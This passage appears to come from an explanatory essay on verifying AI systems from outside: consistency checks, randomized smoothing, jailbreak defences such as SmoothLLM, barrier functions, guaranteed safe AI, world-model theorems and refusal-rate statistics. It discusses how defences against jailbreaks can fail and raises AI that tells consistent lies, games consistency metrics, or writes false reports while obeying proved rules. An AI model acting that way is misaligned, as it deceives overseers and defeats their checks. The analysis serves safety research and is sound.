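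An analyst needs only the forecasts and the logical relations between the events to calculate this profit. The forecaster could be a person, a formula or a neural network, and the events could be decades away.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives a general way to test systems whose answers people can't judge. A consistency check is a rule that if inputs are related in a certain way, their correct answers must also be related in a certain way. A system that violates the rule must be wrong on at least one of the inputs, though the check doesn't show which.

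The first test used Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. Without pawns or castling, rotating the board makes no difference to the game, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Across 200,000 pawnless positions, rotating the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. In a position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move, then lowered the chance to zero once Black had made that move. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still make rare errors that a beginner could recognise.

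Fluri and colleagues then asked two language models for forecasts. The table gives the percentage of cases with a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the first check, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

| What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
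| Paraphrases of a question get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last rule holds because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. The more capable model improved greatly on the simple checks but only a little on this one.

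Improving results on one check did not improve results on the others. Instructing GPT-4 to write the opposite question and answer both together reduced violations of the first rule from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

The method also works for decisions. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's record worse. A rule that favours a suspect for having committed an extra crime is hard to defend, even if people disagree about who deserves bail.

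### Does consistency predict accuracy?

If consistent forecasters also tended to be accurate, a developer could estimate a forecaster's accuracy years before the outcomes were known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared results on ten consistency checks with the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

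One measure of inconsistency between forecasts is based on betting and is more sensitive near 0 and 1. The probabilities given to an event and its opposite should add up to 1. The pairs 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.89 and 0.01, are both off by 0.1, but the first scores 0.01 and the second almost 0.06, because a forecast of 1 percent is a strong claim that the other forecast contradicts. With 0.01 as the threshold for failure, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed this check on more than half of the pairs.

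The most informative check was that P(A) × P(B given A) should equal P(A and B). Violations of it had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the check that P(A) and P(not A) should sum to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that did better on this check tended to be less accurate. Always answering 50 percent passes this check and two of the others, which may partly explain why it is a poor guide to accuracy.

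Andrews and Sarkar found a strong relationship between guaranteed profit and Brier score in newer models. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 events concerning the next day's return, each in a separate session. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's probabilities ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked, while the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91.

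Even so, a model's coherence can vary with the prompt and the questions. Adding a news headline to the prompt made forecasts from one of the models less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on checks among the outcomes of a single event, such as assigning lower probabilities to higher bitcoin prices. A developer who used only such checks would get a more flattering result.

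A correlation across existing models does not mean that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of inconsistency, neither its accuracy nor its results on other checks reliably improved. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, studied a forecaster that uses GPT-5.1 and searches the news, and found that it was still inconsistent. They compared several repairs:

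- A language model with no special training reconciled the forecasts and removed every violation, but the Brier score got 4 percent worse.
- A mathematical adjustment to a nearby consistent set of forecasts also removed every violation and improved the Brier score by about 3 percent.
- A small model that Yuan and colleagues trained to read the forecaster's reasoning removed between 82 and 90 percent of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent.

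Without the reasoning, the small model's improvement in Brier score fell to 2.7 percent. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from evidence in the reasoning that the logical relations alone do not contain.

### Consistent and wrong

If all of a system's answers are correct, they must be consistent, but they can be consistent and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, who will still be wrong about nearly everything.

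A safety inspector who checks only whether a medical chatbot gives the same answer when a question is paraphrased would pass a chatbot that always says a dangerous drug is harmless. The check works best on errors that appear or disappear when irrelevant features of the question change, and it misses errors that are the same every time.

Lies are harder to detect. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might help, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That assumption is plausible for a system that makes up each answer separately, but less plausible for a more capable system that can work out what a consistent false account would require.

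Training on the checks could weaken them further. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy a consistency measure without becoming more accurate, which would be another case of Goodhart's law. Training on the actual outcomes of forecasts looks safer. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes work in which such training also reduced the profit a bettor could guarantee. Consistency then remains a separate check, because the training did not directly reward it.

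### A certificate from noisy copies

Testing does not show what happens on inputs nobody tried. For one kind of invariant, that a small change to an image should not change its label, researchers can extend the conclusion from a sample to every input in a region. Image classifiers often violate this invariant. An attacker can change the label by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice.

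Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier around the old one. For each image, a program

1. makes many copies and adds random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*;
2. runs the original classifier on each copy;
3. returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker would have to change the image to change the result. If the original classifier gives the most common label with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and the next most common with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>, then no change smaller than *R* can do it, where

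*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area under the curve to its left. For *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 it is 1.28, and for *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.1 it is −1.28, so *R* = 1.28*σ*.

An image with only one pixel shows why. The image is a point on a line, and its noisy copies form a bell curve around that point. Suppose the classifier labels 90 percent of the copies "cat" and the rest "dog". The attacker moves the point, and the curve with it, until "cat" loses its majority. This takes the least movement if the "dog" region is everything beyond 1.28*σ* on one side of the original point. Moving the point 1.28*σ* in that direction then puts exactly half of the curve in the "dog" region.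 If the "dog" labels are anywhere else, the attacker has to move the point at least as far.

The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, which could be a network of any size, so it is unusually close to a control-volume result. The analyst doesn't know what the network does with an image and has no law that describes it. But the analyst added the noise and so knows its distribution, which can be used in place of such a law.

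### What the certificate costs and covers

The analyst has to estimate *p*<sub>A</sub> by sampling. For photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues sampled 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image. This limited the chance of a false certificate to 0.1 percent. Even if all 100,000 copies had received the same label, the certificate would have reached only about 4*σ*.

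A larger *σ* gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues chose the best *σ* for each size of change:

| Size of change | Images with the correct label and a certificate | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of size 1.0 could turn a single pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by about 3 percent each. A sticker on a road sign or a slight turn of the camera could easily exceed that. Cohen and colleagues proved that an analyst who knows only the two probabilities can't certify any larger region. The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a confident mistake can also have a large radius.

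The method is harder to apply to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that a language model reads discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so adding a little Gaussian noise to a word has no clear meaning.

SmoothLLM instead changes random characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. It aims to stop jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this is rarely true, because the success rate of real attacks falls exponentially rather than dropping suddenly to zero. If an attack works 80 percent of the time and each changed character halves its success rate, it still works 2.5 percent of the time after five changes.

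The paper therefore replaces "always fails" with "fails with at least a certain probability", and estimates the probability from two families of attack. The new assumption is more realistic, but it makes the guarantee weaker than the image certificate, because the guarantee now depends on how known attacks behave, and a new attack could behave differently.

Researchers have also applied smoothing to models that answer questions about images. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) tries to reduce the number of samples, since these models are slow and the usual method needs tens or hundreds of thousands per input. Its certificates cover changes to the image but not to the accompanying text.

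### Proof at the edge of a safe set

An analyst who knows how a system moves does not need noise or sampling, and may only need to examine the edge of the region where the system is safe.

Suppose a tank overflows if the water is more than 2 metres deep. A drain lowers the level by *x* metres an hour when the depth is *x*, and a pump raises it by *u* metres an hour:

d*x*/d*t* = *u* − *x*

With the pump at 1.5, when the depth is 2 metres it changes by 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 metres an hour. The depth can't jump, so to exceed 2 metres it would have to rise through 2, where it is always falling. A tank that starts at or below 2 metres will therefore never overflow. The engineer didn't have to calculate how the level moves below the edge.

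Control engineers call a region forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside, and *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety this way. The engineer describes the region with a function *h* that is positive inside and zero at the edge, here *h* = 2 − *x*. *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)* (2020) describes an older kind of certificate, which requires that the system never move towards danger. The tank is safe, but it would fail that test with this *h* because it moves towards the edge as it fills from empty to 1.5 metres.

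The same idea can make an unknown controller safe. Suppose a neural network now sets the pump, which can run at up to 3. The engineer lets *h* fall, but more and more slowly near the edge:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −2*h*

Substituting the equation for the tank gives *u* ≤ 4 − *x*. At a depth of 1 metre the limit is 3, which allows any command the network can give. At 1.5 metres the limit is 2.5, and at 2 metres it is 2, which only balances the drain. A simple program can replace any higher command with the limit, and the tank will not overflow whatever the network outputs. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) gives the general condition that, in every state, some available command must satisfy such an inequality. For the tank, switching off the pump always does.

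This resembles a control surface drawn in the space of possible depths instead of around the physical tank. The engineer checks what could cross the surface and ignores the network. As with the passive electrical boxes, the guarantee holds whatever is inside, so it covers any network. But the engineer has to know the equation of motion. If the equation leaves out rain that adds another 0.3 metres an hour, and the network keeps the inflow as high as it can, the level will settle at 2.15 metres.

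The engineer also needs a precise definition of the safe region. A depth of 2 metres is easy to specify, but nobody has a formula for harmful text. *BarrierSteer* (2026) instead uses a classifier that learns to separate safe from unsafe patterns in a language model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it writes. The method then steers those states away from the unsafe side. It substantially reduced successful attacks in experiments, but the paper states that its guarantee depends on the learned boundaries capturing the intended property. If the classifier puts a boundary in the wrong place, the method can keep the states on the side labelled safe and still allow harmful text.

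### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

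For the tank, these are the equation, the limit of 2 metres and the calculation at the edge. The paper argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as companies in other safety-critical industries already do.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, began a programme along these lines in 2024. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" whose safety people could verify mathematically. Human experts would write and review the world models and specifications with help from AI assistants, according to ARIA's call for proposals.

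The world model is the most obvious difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research areas but says that such models "remain challenging to construct". An assistant that gives people advice would need a model of how they react to that advice. The specification is also hard because, as Byrnes said of AGI, nobody can list in advance everything a very general system should and shouldn't do.

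Supporters can reply that a world model need not be exact if it allows for the worst case. For the tank, the engineer could allow for any rainfall up to 0.5 metres an hour and lower the limit on the pump to 3.5 − *x*. The guarantee would then hold in rain up to that rate, but the pump would run more slowly than necessary on dry days. The disagreement is largely about how widely this approach can be used. A model that allowed for everything that might follow from an email could rule out sending any email at all.

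*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a more abstract objection, arguing that any sound verification system has a limited descriptive capacity, so there will be safe cases it can't prove safe, however much computing power is available. This limit matters more if someone has to verify whatever system a company has trained than if developers can choose a design they know how to verify. Programmers have known of similar theorems for decades and still prove many useful programs correct.

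According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has since turned away from its original plans for one of its technical areas and put more effort into a general set of tools for mathematical assurance. It now concentrates on verified software for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control. One reason, according to an interview that ARIA (2025) published, is that AI may change society sooner than expected, so the programme has to make a difference sooner, and researchers find out more quickly whether something works in information technology. The change suggests that the programme's leaders saw a narrower goal as more useful in the time available, though it does not refute the original proposal.

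The narrower goal is to verify the ordinary software around an AI system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that proof cannot remove every risk but predicts that it could secure a large share of the vulnerable components. Producing verified software used to take an enormous amount of skilled labour, but AI coding agents may now make it much cheaper.

*Containment Verification* (2026) applies proof at the point where an AI agent's requests reach the software that carries them out. Like the limit on the pump, the guarantee doesn't depend on what is inside, in this case the agent's goals or parameters. It can cover any rule that a programmer can define in terms of actions and the system's state, such as a ban on deleting files without permission. It doesn't cover hardware faults or information leaked through timing. Truthfulness and manipulation are also excluded, because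 they depend on what the agent's words mean. An agent could obey every proved rule about which files it may open and then write a false report about their contents.

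## What does competent behaviour reveal about what is inside?

Whether a false report is a lie or a mistake depends on what the agent that wrote it knows and wants. Behavioural checks do not usually establish either. But some theorems show that a system that does well enough on enough tasks must contain certain information. An analyst could use such a theorem to infer a fact about the inside of a system from a record of its success at the boundary.

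### The good regulator theorem

W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety limited the greenhouse controller, proved an early theorem of this kind with Roger Conant. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970), they consider a system in a random state, a regulator that responds to the state with an action, and an outcome that depends on both. They call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, and they prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state with the same action.

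*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. The regulator could produce the same outcome in all three, but in the first state it tosses a coin between an action that produces that outcome and one that doesn't. That outcome then has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always takes the better action, the entropy falls to zero. The general proof works the same way. Whenever a regulator randomises between actions with different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by favouring the outcome that is already more common. A regulator that minimises entropy can therefore randomise only between actions with the same outcome, which Conant and Ashby count as needless complexity.

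Conant and Ashby concluded that the theorem changes "the status of model-making from optional to compulsory", and that a brain must model its environment to regulate it well. But they count a regulator as a model if its actions are any function of the system's states, even a function that ignores those states. A controller that always presses a lamp's master switch therefore counts as a model of the lamp, even if it has no information about the lamp. Conant and Ashby acknowledged the general problem that one could seemingly make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definitions.

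The theorem has other weaknesses. A thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit counts as a good regulator because its outcome entropy is very low. The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the system's whole state, so it never has to infer any of it. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023), John Wentworth points out that a regulator can act as if it had reconstructed the state without doing so internally. He proposes a modified theorem with conditions under which the regulator must build a model. A 2025 version by Virgo and colleagues makes a more modest claim. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates it, an outside observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates. These beliefs are part of the observer's description, and the regulator need not represent them.

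### Coping with a changed world

A regulator with one fixed task may need very little information. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, reach a stronger conclusion by requiring a system to perform well after its world changes. They describe the task with a causal influence diagram that has one decision and one utility, and make these assumptions:

- the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility, as when a system labels photographs;
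- the best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment;
- the system knows what has changed;
- its regret, the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy, is at most *δ* after any local change to any variable, such as forcing it to a fixed value, or any random mixture of such changes.

Richens and Everitt prove that, except in finely tuned environments, such a system's policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility.

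Suppose a diagnostic system scores one point for correctly labelling a patient "infected" or "healthy". It has no test results, and 20 percent of patients are infected, though the analyst does not know this. The system answers "healthy". The analyst then tells it that contaminated water has infected a random fraction *q* of all patients. The proportion infected becomes *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.2, which reaches one half when *q* = 0.375. An optimal system changes its answer at that point. The analyst can therefore vary *q* until the answer changes, solve *q* + (1 − *q*)*p* = ½ for the original rate *p*, and find that it was 0.2.

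The analyst can use similar questions to identify causes. Suppose infected patients often have a fever. The analyst tells the system that a drug has given everyone a fever, and searches for the switching point again. If the switching point is still 0.375, giving everyone a fever has not changed the infection rate, so fever is not a cause of infection. A system that had learned only the correlation between fever and infection could not reliably give the right answer.

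An imperfect system gives a less precise estimate. If *δ* = 0.1, it may switch anywhere between *q* = 0.31 and *q* = 0.44, so the analyst's estimate of the infection rate could be anywhere from 11 to 27 percent. If *δ* = 0.01, the range is 19 to 21 percent. The error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and it can hide weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also recovered causal models in simulation, using 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

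The theorem holds for any architecture and training method, so it shares the generality of control-volume analysis. Its main weakness is the last assumption, because no real system has shown low regret after every possible change to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect an analyst could still recover part of the model from a less robust system. They also expected that the first assumption could be dropped, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the theorem in 2025 to tasks where decisions do affect the environment.

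### Reading a probability from a first move

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the world fixed and varies the goal. The world has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes in a given state never change. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal, and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

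Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth *n*,

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − *δ*) × chance that the best possible agent succeeds

If the best agent would succeed 80 percent of the time and *δ* = 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 percent of the time.

Suppose the agent is a robot, and a stiff door opens on 30 percent of its pushes. The analyst wants to find this number without going near the door, and gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

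- turn left first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times;
- turn right first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

The turns have no effect on the door. They only show which option the robot has chosen. The binomial distribution gives the chances of success:

| *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
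| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The analyst raises *k* until the robot turns left, which an optimal robot first does at *k* = 3. The estimate is (3 − ½)/10, or 25 percent. The analyst can stop the robot after each turn, so nobody has to push the door. The analyst can recover the probabilities for the whole environment by asking similar questions about every state, action and result. Richens and colleagues call these recovered probabilities a world model.

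A robot with *δ* = 0.5 might first turn left at *k* = 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate would be 15, 25 or 35 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in estimating a probability *P* is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

Ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21, because each push takes two steps, reaching the door and getting a result, and the first turn adds one more. For an optimal robot, the bound is 0.145. For *δ* = 0.5 it is 0.205, and reducing it to 0.01 would require goals with about 4,200 pushes. For small *δ* and large *n*, the error shrinks faster, roughly as *δ*/√*n* plus a term in 1/*n*. Even an agent that often fails must have accurate information about its world if it keeps to its bound on very long goals.

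Rare events are harder to recover. If the door opens on one push in a thousand, a goal with 50 pushes gives a bound of about 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. A perfect robot would answer every 50-push question just as it would if the door never opened, so an analyst might not be able to tell whether the system had learned about a rare disaster.

The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. Suppose the robot only has to get the door open with its first action, and pushing and pulling work equally well. Either action is optimal whether the chance of success is 1 percent or 99 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent for one-step goals need not reveal anything about the size of any probability.

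### Testing the recovery method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and queried them with goals of different depths. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
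|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption for any useful *δ*. The method still worked well for agents with low average regret. That is encouraging, because a developer is much more likely to know a system's average performance than its worst-case performance.

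Each agent in the experiment learned a model from its experience and planned with it, so the experiment did not test whether competent agents must contain a model. The recovery method used only the agents' choices. Errors in the agents' own models probably explain why increasing the depth from 50 to 600 hardly helped.

Researchers have also found world models by looking inside networks that nobody designed to have them. Richens and Everitt describe a language model that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

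### What the analyst has to know first

The theorem needs evidence of competence, which is hard to get from outside. To calculate regret exactly, an analyst has to know how well the best possible agent would do, and that depends on the probabilities the method is supposed to find. Success rates give a rougher upper bound on regret. If the robot succeeds at a goal 60 percent of the time, *δ* for that goal is at most 0.4, since no agent can succeed more than 100 percent of the time. But an analyst who watches the robot push the door to measure its success rate could estimate the door's probability of opening directly, by counting how often it opens.

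The method is more useful when an analyst has other reasons to trust the system's competence. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models of domains that people do not yet understand, and using those models to check the system's plans. The extracted model would approximate the real environment, and its accuracy would improve with the system's ability to achieve long goals.

"Contain" also has a limited meaning here. A huge table that listed the right first move for every goal would contain the probability that the door opens, because anyone could work it out from the entries. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The method can also miss knowledge, because an agent might know exactly how often the door opens but plan badly, and its choices would then be a poor guide to what it knows.

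The theorem also implies that if a system cannot have learned how some part of the world works, it can't be reliably good at long tasks that depend on that part. This limit resembles the one on opening a safe with a 3-bit message, and it would hold however capable the system was. To apply the limit, a developer would have to show that the system lacked the information, which is difficult for a language model trained on much of the internet.

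### Extensions and replies in 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The first is that the agent never acts randomly. Agents that act randomly also reveal the probabilities if *δ* is less than one half, although the bound is worse. The proof fails at one half because an agent could then toss a coin for every first move and reveal nothing.

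Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The analyst can ask the robot to choose between the door opening on one push and the door staying shut for several pushes in a row. If the chance of opening is 0.3 on each push, the chance of staying shut is 0.7³, or 0.343, for three pushes and 0.240 for four. An optimal robot therefore chooses staying shut when the alternative is three pushes, and opening when it is four. From those two choices alone, the analyst can conclude that the probability of the door opening on a push is between 0.276 and 0.318.

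Cifuentes also removes the assumption that the agent can see the state of the world. The theorem still holds if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can recognise them. The best policy is to choose a first move and then act at random until the right events have happened. The agent uses its knowledge only to choose the first move, and it may achieve its goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and might fail if the agent loses points for taking a long time. So the theorem depends on the kind of goal an analyst uses, and its either-or goals are unlike most real tasks.

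*World Models in Pieces* (2026) questions the assumption of general competence, arguing that universally competent agents are generally unattainable in a world much larger than the agent, and that real abilities are local. An agent with local abilities has to learn only the transitions that matter for the goals it can achieve. For other transitions, its behaviour reveals less about the environment, and a model recovered from that behaviour may be wrong. An analyst would therefore have to know which parts of the recovered model to trust.

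The earlier theorems also assume that the agent receives an explicit label for its task or for the change in its environment. The analyst varies the label and observes how the policy changes. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, the agent sees only its own history, with no label, so any information about the world has to be in its memory. This is closer to the case of an agent that must work out from experience what sort of environment it is in.

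### Why goals are harder to infer than beliefs

In the door example, the analyst knew the robot's goal because the analyst had set it. Richens and colleagues compare their problem with two older ones. In planning, someone knows the world and the goal and works out a policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, someone knows the world and the policy and tries to work out the goal, expressed as a reward. Their theorem recovers the world from the goal and the policy.

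Inverse reinforcement learning has no comparable guarantee in a single environment. Suppose a robot always cleans the kitchen when it could have cleaned the garage. Two of the rewards that fit this behaviour are:

- 1 point for the kitchen and 0 for the garage;
- 0 points for both.

Under the second reward, every choice is optimal, including the kitchen. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified this problem in 2000, and it applies to any behaviour. More realistic rewards can also produce the same behaviour. The robot might value a clean kitchen or its owner's praise for cleaning it, and an analyst could tell which only by finding a situation where the two lead to different behaviour, such as a day when the owner is away. Moving the coin in CoinRun was an experiment of this kind. Richens and colleagues cite a 2016 result that an analyst can fully determine a reward only by knowing the optimal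 policy in several environments.

Even that result assumes that the policy is optimal. Suppose the robot chooses the kitchen 90 percent of the time. A common model of imperfect choice is

chance of choosing the kitchen = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*βd*</sup>)

Here *d* is how much more the robot values the kitchen than the garage, and *β* is how reliably it acts on its values. A chance of 90 percent means that *βd* is about 2.2, and many pairs of numbers have that product:

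- *d* = 2.2 and *β* = 1, a robot with a clear preference and moderate reliability;
- *d* = 0.22 and *β* = 10, a robot that hardly cares but chooses carefully;
- *d* = −2.2 and *β* = −1, a robot that prefers the garage and systematically makes the wrong choice.

Only the product affects the output, as with the parameters *a* and *b* earlier. Observing the robot in more environments doesn't help if it is wrong in the same way in all of them.

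A preference for simple explanations will not reliably rule out the third robot, odd as it is. Its description differs from the first only by two minus signs, so it is hardly more complicated. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann make this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). The analyst therefore has to assume something about how the system makes mistakes, and that assumption has to come from outside the calculation, like the pressure on the ring in the widening pipe.

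Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for any goal that depends on the variables in it. A system that wanted to protect a hospital and one that wanted to sabotage it could therefore have the same model of the hospital. This is a serious gap for safety, because recovering that model would show how much harm the system could do but not whether it would do any.

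### Asking a language model what it prefers

Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), tested whether a single utility function could explain a language model's choices across many scenarios. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. No such function can fit a model that prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. They report that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and argue that adjusting a model's external behaviour may not be enough to control it.

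Coherent preferences are evidence that a model's answers follow a pattern rather than being random, but they are weaker evidence that the model has a goal. A model that always chose the option that came first alphabetically would have perfectly coherent preferences, but nobody would conclude that it valued alphabetical order. A stronger test would be whether the same preferences predict what a model does when it is carrying out a task and nobody has asked about its values.

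The answers can also depend on the form of the question. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90 percent of the time when A comes first, and 50 percent of the time when B comes first. The formula above gives a utility difference of 2.2 for the first order and zero for the second. Averaging the two choice rates gives 70 percent and a utility difference of about 0.85, but this number mixes a preference with a habit of choosing the first option. An analyst can detect this habit by swapping the options. Changes of wording are harder to test for because a question can be worded in so many ways. Fluri and colleagues found that paraphrasing sometimes changed GPT-4's forecasts, and answers about values need the same test before anyone treats them as measurements.

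### Must a capable agent maximise something?

Coherence arguments are meant to show that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it were maximising a utility function. They resemble the Dutch book arguments about forecasts. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. After three swaps, it would have the item it started with and three pence less. A capable agent should avoid losing money for nothing, so its preferences should not form a circle.

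Even if the arguments work, their conclusion is weak, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives a point for behaving in exactly that way. Richens and colleagues make a related point about theorems that fit a utility function and beliefs to an agent's choices. It may be possible to fit both to an agent that acts entirely at random, but that wouldn't show that the agent has learned anything about its world.

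The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the arguments fail, because no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. His objection concerns agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, and still has none if breakfast is added to either. It does prefer Rome with breakfast to Rome without. It might swap Rome with breakfast for Oslo, then Oslo for Rome without breakfast, and so lose the breakfast for nothing. But it can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. It would then refuse the second swap and go to Oslo, even though it has no ranking of the two cities for an analyst to find.

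## When does a check at the boundary give a false answer?

An analyst who checks a system at its boundary relies on a record of what the system did there. Even valid reasoning from that record can lead to a false conclusion if the record is short, unrepresentative or incomplete.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row would be 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5 percent. With a higher failure rate, the chance would be even smaller. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1 percent.

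If *n* trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The statistician James Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* says that every practising surgeon should know it. A surgeon who has performed 30 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 10 percent.

A limit of 0.1 percent may be far too high. A chatbot that received ten million dangerous requests a year could comply with 10,000 of them and stay within that limit. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

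According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, the rule also requires independent trials, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Suppose the developer wrote 100 requests and made 30 versions of each by changing the wording. If the chatbot always treats the versions of a request alike, the developer has run only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3 percent.

The limit applies only to requests drawn the same way as the test requests. Suppose the test was entirely in English, but 5 percent of real requests are in other languages and the chatbot complies with 10 percent of those. Its real failure rate is at least 0.5 percent, five times the limit. Testing it on more English requests would lower the limit and make the error worse.

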